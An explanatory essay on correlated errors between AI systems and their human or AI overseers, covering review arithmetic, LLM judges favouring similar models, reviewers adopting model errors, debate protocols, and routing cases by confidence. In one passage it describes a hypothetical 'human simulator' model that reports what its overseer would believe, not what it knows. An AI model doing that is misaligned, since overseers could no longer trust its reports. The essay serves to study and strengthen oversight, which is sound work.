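Rechecking the cases where a model and an expert agree requires knowing the correct answers, which a hospital seldom has for its current patients. Once a model is in use, the main safeguard is often a person who reviews its answers, perhaps one of the experts who supplied its labels. The review helps only if the reviewer is right when the model is wrong. A correlated failure occurs when a system and its checker are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

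### The arithmetic of review

In the example with types A and B, the copying model is wrong on 10% of cases and an expert on 26%. Suppose an expert judges each new case and objects whenever the model's answer differs from their own. The model errs only on type B, where experts are wrong 80% of the time, so both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% of cases, and the expert catches one in five of the model's errors. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.10 × 0.26 = 2.6% of cases, and the expert would catch about three quarters of the model's errors.

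Adding reviewers from the same pool can make this worse:

| Who has to object | Errors let through if all errors were unrelated | Errors actually let through | Correct answers challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2.6% | 8.0% | 18% |
| Most of three experts | 1.7% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Any of three experts | 0.2% | 5.1% | 44% |

All figures are shares of all cases. A majority vote lets more errors through than a single expert because an expert who gets a type B case right is usually outvoted. If any single objection were enough to act on, the experts would catch nearly half of the errors, but they would also challenge 44 correct answers in every 100 cases.

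A more careful reviewer doesn't help either. An expert who made no mistakes on type A but kept the misconception about type B would be 92% accurate instead of 74%, and would still approve the system's wrong answers on the other 8% of cases.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for shared errors. If two judges have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

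P(both wrong) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess. For the copying model and one expert, the excess is 5.4% of cases, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.41.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority output. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating matching outputs as correct.

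Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers ran each version on a million random tests and compared its output with a heavily tested reference program's. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time.

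With those failure rates, if the errors had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of these tests eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

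The programmers had not copied each other, but they shared gaps in their knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and some parts of the problem may have been harder than others. A model and its reviewer can therefore fail on the same cases even if the model never learned from the reviewer's labels, although learning from them adds another cause of shared failures.

The experiment used one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if failures were independent, not that it is useless. Some of the method's proponents criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements.

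### AI models that check other models

Developers now often use one language model to check another, because models are cheaper and faster than people. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similar errors affect such checks. Their measure, CAPA, modifies the error consistency metric in two ways. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options. The probabilities matter because if one model splits its probability 49 to 51 between two options and another splits it 51 to 49, their top answers differ even though their predictions are nearly identical.

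For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(option)·p₂(option)

Chance agreement depends on the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, written p̄₁ and p̄₂. It assumes that unrelated models spread the rest evenly over the k − 1 wrong options:

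c_exp = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models always put all their probability on one of four options, and each is right 60% of the time. Both are right on 50% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 20%, so their observed agreement (c_obs) is 0.70. Chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 ≈ 0.41, and CAPA is about 0.49. Ordinary error consistency would be 0.58, because it also counts as agreement the 10% of questions on which the models give different wrong answers.

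Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions. The judges had no answer key. The more similar a model was to its judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model judged a much smaller Qwen2.5 model to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

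Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that language models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. This happened because a judge that shares a model's wrong answer marks it as correct. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. Test labels from experts distort a model's score in the same way.

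Kim and colleagues also measured shared errors directly, using published answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with accuracy in 130 models when they compared each one only with similarly accurate models from other developers.

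A more capable overseer may therefore share more of a capable model's mistakes. The reason is unclear. The questions that accurate models still get wrong may be the most misleading ones. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and accurate models would be more likely to choose those. But Goel and colleagues found that models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause.

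The pattern has continued in newer models. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on 4,264 financial questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of them, compared with the roughly 45 expected if their failures were unrelated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimating quantities that are hard to look up tended to miss on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlations between pairs of models were about 0.65 after the researchers reduced the influence of extreme values. Averaging many models would leave most of this shared error in place.

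*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates how much a panel of AI judges loses to shared errors. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent judges. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

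### Finding shared errors without correct answers

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked each model separately about two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error.

The check fails when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. Across the researchers' tests, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. An expert's misconception is likely to escape the check for the same reason. A dermatologist who believes a pale mole is benign, for example, will also deny that it is malignant.

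### Errors that reviewers pick up from the model

Reviewers usually see the model's answer before they judge a case, and it can change their minds, which the example has so far ignored. If an expert in the example adopts the copying model's answer in half of their disagreements, the expert's accuracy rises from 74% to 82%, because the model is usually right when they disagree. But the expert now catches one of the model's ten errors instead of two. A manager who measured only the expert's accuracy would see an improvement and miss the drop in errors caught.

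Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that people tended to fail on the same items as the model Claude Sonnet. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or a chatbot was being deceptive, and took the most common answer of three people on each item. Without help, these committees were right on 62.5% of all items but only 36.7% of those Sonnet got wrong. They had not seen Sonnet's answers, so this gap of 26 percentage points reflects overlap that already existed. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, their accuracy on the items it had got wrong fell by a further 16 points, to 20.6%, while their accuracy on the items it had got right rose by 7 points.

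The model's influence may not explain all of the further drop, because Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison as a controlled experiment. Sonnet's benchmark answers also came from separate runs, so people sometimes saw different advice. Still, people rarely picked the right answer even when it was on the screen. In one set of deception tests, when the model's top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of those who chose a candidate picked the right one.

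Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested more directly how an AI's help influences human reviewers. Separate groups of people checked facts in sentences written by Gemini, each with a different kind of help from an AI fact-checker. People who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unaided reviewers on sentences the AI had misjudged. People who saw only its search results and quotations from sources did better than unaided reviewers on sentences it had judged correctly (79% against 71%) and no worse on the others.

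A model's influence on people can outlast its advice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people did a simulated medical task, some with suggestions from a biased AI. Those who had received the suggestions kept making the AI's errors after the suggestions stopped. The AI's supposed authority also matters. In a 2026 experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, participants corrected harsh scores less when told the scores came from an AI.

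The two sources of overlap need different remedies. Asking reviewers to write down an answer before they see the model's can reduce its influence, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of rule made people rely on AI less. But it doesn't correct a misconception the reviewer already had. If reviewers absorb a model's errors and later label data for its successor, they pass those errors on to the new model.

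### A model that reports what its overseer would believe

A model that copies experts' errors may simply lack the information to avoid them. Researchers in AI alignment worry about a model that has the information to answer correctly but has learned to give the answer its overseer expects. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) called such a model a human simulator in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The developers train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using situations in which they are sure of the answer. Two strategies would answer all the training questions correctly. The AI could report what its own internal model of the vault implies, or it could report what a person watching the camera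 would believe. The strategies give different answers only when people are mistaken, and the developers have no correct labels for those situations.

If some labels are wrong, training can favour the human simulator. On a type B case, training would penalise a truthful model for disagreeing with most of the experts' labels, but not a model that predicted the experts' beliefs. A model that perfectly predicted one reviewer's answers would be wrong on 26% of cases, and the reviewer would not object to any of those errors.

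Testing answers alone cannot distinguish a human simulator from a model with an ordinary inherited error, but the two need different remedies. Better labels on type B cases would give a model with an inherited error information it lacked. A human simulator might learn only that the overseer is now better informed, and keep reproducing the overseer's remaining mistakes. The argument shows that both strategies fit the training data, but not which one a real model would learn. The experiments on weak supervisors provide only indirect evidence on that question. Student models often avoided copying errors that were hard to predict, but copied them when the question included the supervisor's opinion.

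### Debate with a fallible judge

One proposal for overseeing capable models is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges the smaller questions that decide the dispute. Asking many similar questions can compensate for the person's random errors. It doesn't help when the person is systematically wrong, so the debate then has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

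Hilton and Irving (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, propose a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They assume the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also replace the judge's answers however he likes on up to a share ε of questions. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument still holds under any set of errors of that size. An argument that rests on a single human judgement would usually fail, because Bob could overwrite that judgement, but one that reaches its conclusion by several separate routes might succeed.

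The proposal depends on which set of questions is used to measure the share that people get wrong. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards those questions. In the worked example, the experts' usual answer is wrong on 10% of cases, but in a debate only about type B cases, the experts would be wrong nearly every time.

In the comments on the proposal, a reader asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no answer key. A respondent suggested checking a sample with larger teams, more expertise and more time, or raising ε until the AI stopped being useful and then lowering it a little, but conceded that the second option "isn't amazing". The reader also objected that Bob might defeat a true claim by overwriting only a tiny fraction of answers, if those were the only ones relevant to it. Hilton and Irving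 call their protocol a partial remedy, and it is unclear how well it would work with debaters of limited ability.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

Another approach is to give each case to whichever judge is more likely to be right. Jain and colleagues had their AI fact-checker rate 1,918 sentences, 50 times each, and measured its confidence by the share of ratings that agreed. The AI was 87.7% accurate, and a majority vote of people was 80.6% accurate. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and letting them see the AI's evidence raised it to 91.3%.

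The researchers chose the confidence cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly too high. The correct answers also came from people, though more careful ones, so the study could not detect errors they shared with the reviewers. Once people had more practice, showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

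The method works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and people do better than the AI on the cases it hands over. Inherited errors violate both conditions. In the worked example, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 80% on every case, because 80% of experts agree with that answer on both types of case. Its confidence would therefore not show which cases are type B, and a person who received those cases would get four out of five wrong.

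Results on other tasks have been weaker. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and human volunteers on questions that included science, long documents and deception. The model was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, but dividing the cases between them by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement, since always choosing the right judge would have raised accuracy from 65% for Sonnet alone to 78%. But even the best versions of their methods did slightly worse on average than using the more accurate judge throughout. People and models make different mistakes, but nobody has found a reliable way to tell from the case which of them to trust.

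### Mixing overseers with different errors

A developer can also choose overseers based on how their errors differ. Suppose a new reviewer in the worked example makes random errors on 30% of cases of both types. This reviewer is less accurate than the experts, who err on 26%, but lets errors through in 3% of cases instead of 8%. If a case passes only when both the new reviewer and an expert accept it, errors get through in 2.4% of cases.

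Differences in errors can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' labels, in 12 pairings and on 15 tasks. The students improved most on tasks where their errors had been least like the supervisor's. This relationship weakened but remained when the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy. The students also learned new things from their supervisors, correctly answering 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but a copy of the student trained on correct answers got wrong. These are correlations, and the researchers note that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

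One way to get an overseer whose errors differ from the system's is to use people. In Shi and colleagues' study, human errors correlated with model errors at 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated at 0.60. Choosing models from different companies seems to help less. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of open models both accepted a false claim, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. The effect is small because, under the formula for shared errors, two inaccurate judges will often be wrong together even when their errors are uncorrelated.

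Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose models by how differently they write. They collected 38 models' replies to open-ended questions and measured how much two models' replies had in common by how well they compressed together. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

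### Errors that people would not make

This suggests that a model is easier to check if its errors differ from people's, which is true when the reviewer can work out the answer independently. For example, people count objects in a picture better than many models do, so they can easily correct a model that miscounts. In Shi and colleagues' study, people could correct a relatively large share of the model's mistakes about deceptive behaviour, whereas on questions about bias and fairness, the model was more often right where people were wrong.

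Unfamiliar errors may be harder to catch when the reviewer cannot redo the work. Someone checking a long report looks for the kinds of mistakes that people make and may not think to look for others. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises this concern about AI systems that do safety research. It predicts that their mistakes will differ from human ones and that people will be unable to assess some of their arguments. Error consistency compares the answers that the system and the reviewer each give on their own. It can therefore overstate how much protection a reviewer offers, because a reviewer can miss an error they would never have made.

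The paper also argues that as training removes a model's mistakes, those that remain are increasingly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes ten errors, five of a kind that reviewers catch 80% of the time and five of a kind they catch 20% of the time. At first, reviewers catch half of them. If training removes every error they catch, one of the first kind and four of the second remain, and reviewers catching each kind at the same rates will find only 32% of what is left. The model now makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them gets past review. This can happen even if the model's errors don't resemble any that people make.
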